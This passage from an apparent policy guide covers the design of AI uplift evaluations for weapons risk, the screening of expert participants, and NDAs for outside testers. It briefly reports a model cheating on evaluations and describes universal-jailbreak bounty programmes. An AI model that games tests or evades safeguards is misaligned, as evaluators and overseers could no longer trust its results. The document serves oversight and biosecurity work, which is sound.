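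So the final difference was one person. Even the larger gap on the first attempt is weak evidence. If o1 had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least three of the four successful people in its group about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance and that the help from specialists affects how to interpret the success rates. They present it as a test of whether such studies are feasible.

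Their advice on choosing a proxy is probably more useful than the numbers. The procedure must be safe even when a novice gets it wrong, so it can't use harmless ingredients that become dangerous when mixed. It should represent what an attacker in a stated scenario would do, using the equipment they would have. It should also be hard enough that few people succeed without AI, because otherwise there is no room for AI to help. Their own proxy was too easy by that standard. They suggest adding obstacles, such as a time limit or mislabelled samples, to a representative procedure instead of searching for a perfect one.

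Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem. They chose five exercises that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The novices received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Few completed the three core exercises, with or without AI.

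Results on the individual exercises were slightly different. In the group with AI, 68.8% managed to grow cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. The researchers also pooled all five exercises and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a modest harm, no effect and more than a doubling. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered beforehand.

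### From the proxy to the weapon

Proxies let organisers recruit widely, whereas a test using a real pathogen would need a specialised laboratory and far more restrictions on who could enter. If a proxy's procedure is published, other scientists can also repeat it and find its mistakes. The advantage is greater for questions about nuclear weapons, where a proxy might be the only version that an uncleared person can lawfully work on.

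A study that uses a harmless proxy task has to assume, without being able to check, that a model's help with that task predicts its help with the dangerous one. OpenAI, which planned laboratory studies of novices on "harmless proxy tasks", conceded in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would go about making a biological weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, proposes that evaluators name the actor, the tools that actor already has and the bottleneck that the model would remove. If a proxy tests a skill that attackers already have, or can easily hire someone to supply, the result may be precise but show little about whether the model would make an attack easier.

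Suppose a weapons project has six stages and a study tests harmless versions of five of them. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of the five by 1.4, and the stages were independent, the chance of completing all five would rise about 5.4 times (1.4 to the fifth power). The effect on the whole project would depend on the untested stage. If AI multiplied the chance of success there by ten, the total gain would be about 54 times, but if its bad advice halved that chance, the total gain would be about 2.7 times. If the sixth stage required a state's resources, the gain on the other five would make no difference to anyone without them. Real stages also aren't independent. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the estimated gain for completing all three core exercises was 1.32 times, no higher than for a typical single exercise.

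The error can go in either direction. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some exercises, which made success easier than it would be for an attacker. But they allowed only eight weeks and no outside help, which made it harder. Common procedures have many online videos and guides, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. For an obscure procedure without such guides, AI might help more than it did in the trial, or it might know too little to help at all.

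The choice of proxy clearly matters. The gain that Zhang and colleagues measured at a computer was far larger than the 1.42 estimated for laboratory tasks. The two figures measure different things, but a company's view of models from the same year could have been very different depending on which study it had run. Poor hand skills apparently do not fully explain the weak laboratory result. According to Homeland Security News Wire, an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the models often gave wrong advice. Better models might remove that obstacle.

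Harmless written tasks are also becoming less useful for comparing models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". The word "theorized" shows that this relevance, too, is assumed. As models master the easier proxy tasks, evaluators will be tempted to use tasks closer to the real hazard, which fewer people are allowed to see.

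An organiser can test the assumption by writing a small set of sensitive tasks and a larger set of proxies, then having a few vetted specialists grade several models on both. If the models rank in the same order on both sets, the proxies at least measure something relevant. If a model does well on one set and badly on the other, the organiser has learned that the proxies are a poor substitute without showing the sensitive tasks to a hundred people. This still compares one written test with another, so it can't show what a person would achieve in a laboratory.

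### One task, redesigned

Suppose Leila Brandt runs hazardous evaluations for a small charity in Chicago. A retired chemist sends her a task that names a chemical weapon, describes a batch that has deteriorated in storage, and asks for the cause and a remedy.

Brandt and a second chemist first assess how sensitive the task's text is. It is public knowledge, because published histories name the weapon and mention that such chemicals deteriorate. A good answer would be more sensitive. It would bring together scattered facts about a specific weapon and might include unpublished industrial know-how, which could make it controlled technical data. One of Brandt's graders is in Chicago on a work visa, so she can't show him the answer until she knows whether doing so needs a licence.

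She then asks the author whether any of it comes from government work. He once worked for a defence contractor and isn't sure whether one figure came from that work. Brandt doesn't ask which figure, even to edit it out, because it might be classified. She stops using the file, restricts access to it and tells him to take the question to his former employer's security office.

For the replacement, she starts again from the skill she wants to measure, which is working out why a stored chemical has gone bad. In her first draft, she asks why chemicals deteriorate. The question is safe, but every recent model gets it right, so it is no use as a measure. In her second draft, she gives participants an invented storage record for a food flavouring that suggests several possible causes. They have to identify the most likely one and propose a test that would rule out the others. She bases the record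 on a published food-science case and uses nothing from the abandoned file.

The second chemist has seen the original, so Brandt finds a third who hasn't and asks what the new task reminds him of. He says a spoiled shipment of vanilla. If he had named the weapon, she would have changed the task again. Because the text and the expected answer can both be public, she can use the grader on the work visa, recruit students and publish a few examples. She doesn't need to split the task, and she keeps most of the set private only so that models don't learn the answers.

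Brandt records that the proxy leaves out the danger of handling the real chemical, which would make sampling and testing much harder for a novice. She can report whether a model helps people diagnose a spoiled flavouring. She labels any claim about weapons as her specialists' judgement.

In the first trial run, a model answers correctly, then adds an unprompted comparison with how a military agent deteriorates. Brandt removes the conversation from the shared folder before the graders open it and sorts it as a new item.

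## Background checks and other screening of participants

After sorting tasks by sensitivity, organisers have to decide whom to trust with them. Most organisers are companies, universities or contractors that can't ask a government to investigate anyone, so they use checks available to any employer. These checks can expose a false name, an invented degree or a recorded crime, but they reveal little about how a qualified person with a clean record will behave in the future.

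### What each check can find

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Who can run it in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | False names, documents that don't match the applicant | A real expert who later lends out the login | The organiser or a verification company |
| Credentials | Invented degrees and jobs | Skills that have faded, bad intentions | The organiser, usually with the applicant's permission |
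| References | Recklessness or dishonesty that colleagues noticed | Whatever the applicant hid from the referees | The organiser, with extra duties if a company does the interviewing |
| Criminal records | Convictions and some arrests in the places searched | Unreported crimes, most foreign records | Anyone in public court files, or a screening company with written permission |
| Sanctions lists | People whom a government has named | Listed people using other names, and everyone not listed | Anyone |
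| Employer and foreign affiliations | Undeclared jobs, funders and obligations | Arrangements that left no public trace | The organiser, from declarations and public sources |
| Conflicts of interest | Work for a rival, shares, a stake in the result | Interests acquired after the declaration | The organiser |
| Interview | Missing expertise, gaps in the applicant's account | A practised liar | The organiser, but usually without a lie detector, which a 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using |

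Expertise has become harder to test remotely. A written quiz used to show whether an applicant knew virology, but Zhang and colleagues found that novices with chatbots can now outscore experts, so someone who knows very little may pass a quiz taken at home. Screeners can test applicants better by talking to them live about their own work, such as why they chose a particular method and what went wrong with it.

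References are weak evidence because applicants choose their own referees, and many former employers confirm only dates and job titles for fear of a lawsuit. Still, colleagues may know things that don't appear in court records or databases. An organiser can ask every referee the same practical question, such as whether they would leave the applicant alone with an unpublished data set.

American criminal records are scattered across county, state and federal courts, so a commercial report covers only the places the company searched. Private organisers generally can't search the FBI's fingerprint files unless a statute authorises it. A researcher who moved to the United States last year may have a clean American record partly because she has spent so little time there. In England and Wales, an organiser can ask any applicant for a basic certificate, which omits convictions that the law treats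 as spent after a set time. Only certain jobs qualify for a fuller certificate. EU data-protection law allows organisations to handle criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law permits it. An organiser recruiting in several countries therefore probably can't give every applicant the same check.

Sanctions lists are quick to search, and a true match usually rules the person out, because US law forbids most dealings with people on the Treasury's main list. Common names produce false matches, so the organiser has to compare dates of birth before rejecting anyone.

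Screeners can check an applicant's affiliations by asking who pays her, who owns what she produces, and whether any contract requires her to report to another institution. Her papers, patents and grant acknowledgements may show an employer that she left off her CV. A conflict of interest need not exclude her. For example, a chemist who consults for a rival developer could write tasks without seeing the unreleased model, though it would be unwise to let her grade it.

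### Remote applicants under false names

Almost every other check depends on the identity check. If an impostor applies using a real chemist's identity, the university will confirm the chemist's degree, and a search of court records will show the chemist's clean record.

In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to avoid cyberattacks, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a remote software engineer. He had used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. He passed four video interviews, and his background check found no problems because the identity belonged to a real person. The company caught him when his new laptop began loading malicious software. A hazardous evaluation might give an impostor an even better opportunity, since a participant may need only a browser and a login to reach a helpful-only model.

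The easiest defence against impersonation is to contact the expert through an address that the applicant did not supply. If someone applies as Daniel Osei, a virologist in Leeds, from a private email account, the organiser can write to the address on Osei's university page and ask whether he applied. This check fails if the impostor controls the university account or if the expert is cooperating with them, so the organiser should also compare the applicant's face with an identity document on a live call, and preferably in person before the first sensitive session.

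A genuine expert could pass every check and then hand the work to a student or sell the login. A single identity check at recruitment can't detect this, but the organiser can repeat the check at the start of each session, restrict the login to one device, and look for answers that don't sound like the person interviewed. Proctored sessions like those OpenAI held for its biologists make such a handover much harder.

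### Consent and rejection under US law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when an American employer buys a background report from a screening company. According to joint guidance from the EEOC and FTC, the federal agencies for equal employment and consumer protection, the employer first tells the applicant in writing, in a document separate from the application form, that it may use such a report. It then gets written permission and certifies to the screening company that it has done both and will not use the report to discriminate. If it wants to order further reports later in the person's employment, the permission has to make that clear.

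Venable's *Background Check Authorizations and Process* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, warns that local rules may govern when a background check can take place. New York City, for example, generally bars employers from looking into criminal history until they have made a conditional offer.

An employer who is inclined to reject someone because of a background report must first send the person a copy of it and a summary of their rights. The applicant can then point out errors, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. After the final decision, the employer must name the screening company, explain that this company did not make the decision, and tell the applicant how to dispute the report. The applicant can also get another free copy by asking within 60 days, according to the FTC. A malicious applicant may therefore learn which record led to the rejection,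 but the law accepts this risk to protect a much larger number of people from mistakes.

Organisers who phone referees themselves do not have to take these steps. If they pay a company to interview people about an applicant's character, they have extra duties, including telling the applicant about their right to ask what the investigation covers.

These rules were written for employment, and a person paid for one afternoon of questions may not be an employee. FTC staff have read the act to cover contractors and volunteers, but some courts have held that it does not cover contractors. Following the procedure anyway adds little more than a few days.

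The employer has to hold everyone to the same standard, however it gets the information. It should not exclude people over certain criminal records if the rule falls much more heavily on one race or national origin and does not accurately predict who will be reliable. A ban on anyone with a conviction is therefore hard to defend, but a ban on people convicted of selling trade secrets is easier to connect to the work. Employers may not ask medical questions before making a conditional offer, and they may ask an employee such questions only if they have objective evidence that a medical condition makes the employee unable to do the job or a safety risk.

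Employers must keep hiring records for at least a year and then destroy background reports securely. The screening file for a hazardous evaluation is sensitive because it contains the names and addresses of people who have seen weapons-related material.

### Rules that admit only US persons

Copying OpenAI's rule of admitting only citizens and permanent residents could break another law, even if an organiser does it out of concern about export law.

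The U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020) bars employers with more than three employees from refusing to hire a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. The term covers US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. It does not cover people on work or student visas, though rejecting them because of their country of origin can still be unlawful national origin discrimination. A rule that admits only citizens and permanent residents therefore excludes two protected groups, refugees and people granted asylum. Excluding them does not help an employer comply with export law, which counts both groups as US persons.

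The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises employers not to use export rules as a reason to limit jobs to any citizenship or immigration status, because those rules contain no hiring requirements. An employer can hire someone who is not a US person and then apply for a licence if the work involves controlled information. The department also advises keeping any export-control check separate from the form that every new employee completes to show permission to work, and running the check only for people whose jobs involve controlled items.

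The way an employer handles export compliance can lead to civil penalties. In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties in a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, as the trade lawyer Daniel Pickard reported. The department traced the violations partly to the company's handling of export compliance. In another case, a company had accepted only citizens and permanent residents, the same two groups that OpenAI admitted, for contracts where export rules might apply. The company dropped the restriction. The department identified no protected person whom the policy had harmed and closed its investigation without finding a violation.

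The statute has exceptions. An employer may restrict a job by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. This exception covers most work that needs a security clearance. An employer may also prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen.

It is uncertain whether any of this protects a trial participant, because the statute covers hiring for employment and recruiting or referring people for a fee. A contractor that supplies paid experts to an AI company seems to fit that description better than a university that enrols volunteers. An older civil rights law covers contracts in general, and some courts have read it to protect non-citizens from private discrimination. It is safer to decide for each task whether the material is controlled, and to give people who would need a licence only uncontrolled tasks while their applications are pending.

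### The Select Agent Program's assessment

The nearest established model for screening people who work with dangerous biological materials is the US Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program, which regulates laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. According to the program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the FBI assesses everyone who requests access to these materials, the officials responsible for the laboratory's compliance, and the institution itself if it is non-governmental.

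The laboratory must first decide that the person has a legitimate need for access. The applicant, who must be in the United States to apply, then completes a form and supplies fingerprints. FBI analysts search criminal, immigration and national security databases, including classified ones, along with military and veterans' mental health records and Canadian police data. They decide whether the applicant meets the legal definition of a "restricted person", and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture then grants or denies access.

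The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the criteria. They bar anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive, or is in the country unlawfully
- unlawfully uses controlled drugs
- has a formal finding of mental incapacity or a commitment to a mental institution
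- is a national of a country that the US government designates as a sponsor of terrorism, unless a permanent resident, or acts for such a government
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation

Someone is also barred if a federal agency reasonably suspects them of a terrorism offence, of knowingly being involved with a group that commits terrorism or intentional violent crimes, or of working as an agent of a foreign power. No private organiser could apply that test, because the evidence is in files that only the government can open.

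Some criteria exclude people who pose no obvious danger. The rules bar anyone who has used marijuana in the past year, even where state law allows it. From the start of the programme to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, about one for every 177 assessments. This rate is weak evidence of how accurate the screening is, because some of the 500 may have been harmless, people who expected to fail may never have applied, and many of the assessments were presumably renewals.

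In 2008 an approval lasted up to five years, or three for responsible officials, according to a government presentation that also mentions a right of appeal (Weyant, 2008). The U.S. Code still requires laboratories to resubmit names at least every five years, but regulations have since cut the maximum approval period to three years. Between renewals, the FBI's fingerprint system notifies analysts when an approved person is arrested, and another service alerts them to new immigration records for people born abroad. In July 2024 the FBI was monitoring 10,736 people this way.

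For the most dangerous biological agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and keep reassessing it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends a committee that draws on the security, legal and personnel departments. If the laboratory discovers that someone now meets a disqualifying criterion, it must remove their access immediately.

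An evaluator can copy much of this without the FBI. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* defines access as having an agent or being able to get hold of it, and a person who can never do so may enter under escort without an assessment. By the same rule, an evaluator would screen everyone who can open the task files, including the engineer who maintains the server, but not a statistician who receives only scores. The evaluator could also adopt written criteria, a right of appeal and a fixed renewal date. It could not get the continuous arrest notices, and commercial monitoring services, which some employers buy with the worker's permission, are only a partial substitute.

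### A trusted insider

In September and October 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax at an Army laboratory in Maryland since 1980. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. According to the Associated Press (2011), the chair of a National Research Council review called the scientific evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated".

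A court-ordered panel of nine, mostly psychiatrists, studied his medical records. It found that he already had a long history of mental illness when the laboratory hired him, which would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance and therefore from access to anthrax. He had left this history off his medical forms but had named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms. CBS News' *Panel* reports the panel's finding that investigators never interviewed her or read her records.

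CBS News reported that the Army gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigation until 2009.

People around him had seen warning signs. In 2000 he had emailed two colleagues about delusional thoughts, and a therapist later told a court that he had plotted revenge with poison as far back as that year. Investigators found 14 unrecorded withdrawals from the flask they identified as the source, some by other researchers, and about 220 millilitres that his log did not account for. They also found that he had worked unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. The laboratory removed his access to that strain of anthrax only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house.

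The current Select Agent criteria would probably not have stopped him in 2001. The mental health criterion requires a formal finding or a commitment, so a private history of treatment does not meet it. Continued suitability checks might have worked better if colleagues had reported what they knew and someone had acted on it.

The panel also reached its conclusion in hindsight. It knew whom the government blamed and read only one man's records, so it could not measure how many scientists with a similar history have never harmed anyone. Screening out everyone who has had psychiatric treatment would exclude many capable and harmless people, give others a reason to avoid treatment, and often be illegal. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) calls personnel issues among the most difficult and controversial in laboratory security.

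Suspicion can also seriously harm an innocent person. Before investigators settled on Ivins, the public knew Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist, as a person of interest. Genetic analysis traced the spores to a flask he had never had access to, and the government paid him a settlement of about $5.8 million in 2008.

The laboratory's records may be the most useful part of the case for an evaluator. A log of who opened the answer key, when and how often would reveal behaviour that no interview could, but it helps only if someone reads it during the study. Colleagues also need to know whom to tell if a participant starts asking odd questions, and to believe that raising a concern won't automatically end the participant's career.

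### How much a check lowers the risk

The anthrax investigators scrutinised more than 1,000 people before they settled on one. A screener has to find such a person in advance, with far less evidence. The following figures are invented to illustrate the difficulty.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to join an evaluation and one of them is malicious. A check that stops half of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest would turn away about 50 innocent people and admit about 949. The malicious applicant would have a 50% chance of getting through, so the check would lower the risk that any given admitted person is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,900 (0.5 divided by 949.5).

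Of every 100 people the check rejects, about 99 are innocent. An organiser who treats rejection as proof of guilt, or reports rejected people to other recruiters as suspects, would therefore nearly always be wrong.

| Invented assumption changed | Innocent people rejected | Risk among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Check stops 90% of malicious applicants | 50 | 1 in 9,500 |
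| Check stops only 5% of them | 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Check wrongly rejects 20% of the innocent | 200 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ten applicants in 1,000 are malicious | 50 | 1 in 190 |
| One applicant in 10,000 is malicious | 50 | 1 in 19,000 |

A background check that rejects malicious applicants no more often than innocent ones is no better than a lottery. Making a check stricter can even raise the share of malicious people among those admitted, for example if it rejects another 20% of innocent applicants but no more malicious ones. A stricter rule, such as rejecting anyone with a minor conviction, therefore helps only if it rejects a larger share of malicious applicants than of innocent ones.

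If its errors were independent of the first check's, a second check with the same accuracy would lower the risk to about 1 in 3,600 and raise the number of innocent people rejected to about 97. The errors often aren't independent. For example, a stolen identity would defeat the credential check, the criminal search and the sanctions search together.

The number of participants matters as much as the check. If the organiser admits 50 people at random from the screened pool, the chance that the malicious applicant is among them is about 2.6%. If she admits 25 people at random from the original 1,000 without any check, the chance is 2.5%. Halving the group that sees the most sensitive material therefore protects that material about as well as a check that catches half of all malicious applicants. It also avoids offending applicants, but it makes the results less precise.

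The arithmetic leaves out deterrence. An announced check may put off a malicious person who would otherwise have applied, but it may also discourage innocent experts who dislike the intrusion. The calculation covers only people who are already malicious when they apply, so it leaves out participants who become angry a year later or talk too freely. Nobody knows the true inputs, because malicious applicants are rare and those who succeed may never be detected. An organiser therefore can't measure what share of them her check stops.

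### What recruiters disclose

Published accounts of uplift trials describe participants' knowledge in much more detail than their screening, though OpenAI's 2024 paper does list a criminal check. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, ran the study by Zhang and colleagues with SecureBio and university researchers. Scale Labs' account describes the recruits' academic backgrounds and some participants' earlier experience of testing language models. It states that the team protected participants' privacy and kept the question sets confidential, but does not mention identity checks, references or criminal records. Staff may have run such checks without reporting them.

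Novices who answered sanitised questions may have needed little screening. But contractors also recruit for more sensitive work, as SepalAI and Mercor did for Anthropic's trials of Claude without safeguards. In such cases, the AI company may know only that the contractor says a person has been vetted.

Under US law, a firm that compiles background reports for client employers can count as a consumer reporting agency, with legal duties of its own. According to the FTC's *When is an employment background screening company a “consumer reporting agency”?*, these include getting each client to certify that it has notified the applicant and obtained written permission. A contractor that investigates its experts and sells the findings to several AI companies may fall under that rule, so it has a reason to be careful about what it passes on. But if it supplies the experts without the findings, the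 AI company has to trust checks whose results it has never seen.

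## What a nondisclosure agreement should and should not forbid

Once organisers have admitted an expert, they rely mainly on a contract to stop her from passing on what she sees. A nondisclosure agreement can protect the public by keeping dangerous answers from spreading, and it can protect a company by hiding its plans, methods and sometimes its failures. Most agreements serve both purposes, often in the same sentence.

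A useful test of a clause is who would be harmed if the signer broke it. A grader who repeated a model's correct advice on growing a virus could endanger the public. If she said only that the model had refused nothing all week, she would embarrass the company but tell the public something useful. Executive Order 13526 draws a similar distinction for US government secrets, forbidding officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". American contract law sets no such general limit on companies, although courts can refuse to enforce a promise to hide a crime.

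### Who signs

An AI company often has no contract with the experts who do the work, because it hires a contractor or research group that hires them. The company may then be unable to sue an expert who discloses confidential information, and the expert may be unable to sue the company if the contractor loses her personal records. An organiser can address both problems by having the company, the contractor and the expert sign the same agreement.

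OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from the company's contracts with outside testers. The testing organisation must keep secrets and "take all actions reasonably necessary" to protect them, including setting up procedures against unauthorised disclosure.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an outline of its confidentiality procedures in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what the model writes. They refer to the model by an animal codename even when everyone present knows which one it is. New staff rehearse answering awkward questions, and METR logs slips and near-misses. It also warns about leaks that would not occur to most people who sign an NDA. A calendar entry can appear on the display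 outside a meeting room, and telling a journalist that METR has no access to one company's model helps the journalist work out which company's model it does have access to.

METR also tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, and to avoid blanket statements about what a company can do. This rule mainly protects the companies and METR's chances of working with them again.

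The organiser should also promise to protect participants' information, because by the end of screening it may hold an expert's criminal record report, a copy of her passport and her home address. Most of OpenAI's excerpts concern information about OpenAI, so an expert who wants her own details protected as carefully should ask for that in writing.

### What the agreement covers

Secrecy is easiest to justify for task texts, reference answers and dangerous model output, since spreading them could hurt people. OpenAI's definition of confidential information is much broader and includes the terms of the contract, the tester's own work for OpenAI, and anything the tester learns about the company's business.

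A virologist who writes twenty questions for OpenAI may need its permission to reuse them in her own research. The contract exempts knowledge she already had, but she has to show that she had it, so she would be wise to date and file a short list of her existing methods and unpublished work before starting. Keeping the contract's terms secret is harder to defend, because a tester who can't reveal them can't tell readers that the company could veto her report.

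OpenAI also counts the output of "non-public models" as confidential. It defines these as models, including versions and snapshots, that it has not released by the proposed publication date. For an ordinary model, this restriction ends at launch. OpenAI never releases helpful-only versions, so under this definition their output stays confidential even after launch. That is reasonable for dangerous answers, but less reasonable for findings such as how often the model's advice was wrong.

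OpenAI's biological bounties have even broader terms. They pay people who find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to answer a whole set of questions it should refuse. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for one that worked on ten biology and chemistry questions for GPT-5, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions. In both programmes the NDA covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications. In July 2026 the bounty became a continuing private programme with a top reward of $50,000, and OpenAI (2026) still requires everyone it accepts to sign an NDA.

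A jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous to publish while it still works, and the answers may remain dangerous after the company has blocked the prompt. But an agreement that forbids disclosing "findings" and "communications" could also cover the bare fact that someone broke the safeguards in an afternoon, or an email in which the company declines to fix the problem. Keeping that email secret mostly protects the company. An agreement could instead let the finder announce, after a set number of days, that a jailbreak existed and whether the company had fixed it, without giving the prompt.

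Some agreements also forbid experts from revealing that the work took place. This is reasonable while a test is running, because a person known to hold hazardous answers is a target for thieves. Afterwards, the secrecy prevents readers from learning who tested a model and asking them about it. An organiser could keep names private for experts who want that and let the others say they took part.

### How long it lasts and what happens to the files

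When advertising its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts, OpenAI (2023) warned that projects were often subject to NDAs or might "remain confidential for an indefinite period". Membership did not stop experts from publishing their own research. In one of the 2025 contract excerpts, the duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the tester must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets.

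Two years is reasonable for most business information but too short for a dangerous protocol. An answer that would help someone make a weapon in 2026 will probably still help in 2028. Under this excerpt, a company's valuable secret could stay protected for decades while a hazardous answer with no commercial value became free to share, unless another clause or a law covered it. An organiser concerned with public safety would set a short limit for company information and a long one, with periodic review, for hazardous content.

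The excerpts contain no clause on returning or deleting material. Deletion protects the public more directly than most promises, because nobody can steal a file that no longer exists. But it can destroy evidence that a tester needs if the company later disputes her account. Participants could delete everything while the organiser keeps a single encrypted copy for a fixed period, which two people must unlock together. Testers may want the company to delete material too, so that their private questions don't stay in its files. OpenAI says it has offered outside testers "zero-data retention" where they needed it, which means it does not keep the prompts they send.

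### Review before publication

OpenAI's contracts let testers use their work in non-commercial research and publications if they first submit it for written approval. The company says it checks submissions for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It says this review covered METR's report on GPT-5 and the report on o1 by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

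In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the report. Both organisations informally understood that the reviewers would check for confidential information, not approve the conclusions, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included the same note on the NDA and approval.

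Some evidence suggests that OpenAI used this power sparingly. METR's Sato listed what was removed from the GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. METR was also able to publish that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. But readers see only the reports that passed review, so a company's tolerance of one unflattering finding doesn't show what it would do about a worse one.

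METR had obtained better terms before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, in a pilot project that began in February 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They had no right to approve the public report, but received a draft a week beforehand as a courtesy. They could redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected some of its choices, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

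Reviewing a draft for hazards can protect the public, because a scientist may not notice that a harmless-looking detail completes something dangerous. A specialist in the field, not communications staff, should check the draft against a written list of what must stay secret, within a deadline, and explain each cut. If the company may also correct facts, it can send comments that the tester is free to reject.

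### What happens when someone breaks it

American courts usually measure damages for breach of contract by what the other party lost, and they can refuse to enforce an agreed sum that works as a punishment. Contracts therefore deter some leaks better than others. A tester who reveals a launch date could cost a company a measurable amount of money. A tester who posts a dangerous protocol might cost it very little, since the victims would be people outside the contract. A court can order the tester to stop sharing it, but by then other people may have copies.

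Heavy penalties can frighten people out of legitimate criticism. OpenAI once had terms that barred departing employees from disparaging the company and let it cancel equity they had already earned. It voided these terms in May 2024 and said it had never cancelled any equity under them, but the threat may still have kept people quiet.

The organiser needs to hear about mistakes quickly, so penalties should be lighter for people who report their own. If a grader emails a file to the wrong address and admits it within the hour, the organiser has a chance to get it deleted. She may say nothing if she expects to lose her fee and face a lawsuit.

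### The agreement for classified information

The US government's equivalent is Standard Form 312, which people must sign before they see classified information. Anyone can read it online. The table compares it with the OpenAI excerpts, which come from more than one agreement.

| | OpenAI's published excerpts | Standard Form 312 |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Company information, the tester's own work, the contract's terms | Classified information, with or without a marking |
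| Duration | Two years in one excerpt, longer for trade secrets | Life, unless the government releases the signer in writing |
| Publication | OpenAI must approve in writing | A signer unsure whether something is classified must ask first; other agreements and agency rules require full review |
| Consequences | Not in the excerpts | Loss of clearance and job, surrender of earnings from the disclosure, possible prosecution |
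| Reporting wrongdoing | Disclosures that a law or court requires | Existing rights to report to Congress and inspectors general still apply |

The requirement for formal review before publication comes mainly from a second agreement, which people sign before they see intelligence that needs special handling. They must submit relevant writing to the government, which promises an answer within 30 working days. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over his profits from a book he had published without submitting it for review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Five former officials later argued that the review system was too vague and slow to be constitutional, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021.

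A lifelong duty of secrecy suits hazardous biology better than OpenAI's two-year limit. But people who sign the government's agreement get protections that private testers often lack. The form is public, the law limits what officials may classify, and the agreement preserves the right to report wrongdoing through approved channels. A company that copied only the lifelong duty would adopt the strictest part of the government's system without these protections.

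### Whether broad agreements silence testers

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside testing only partly solves this problem if the company decides what the testers may publish. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, asked the US standards agency NIST to set standards for testers' independence, including in deciding which results to report and to whom.

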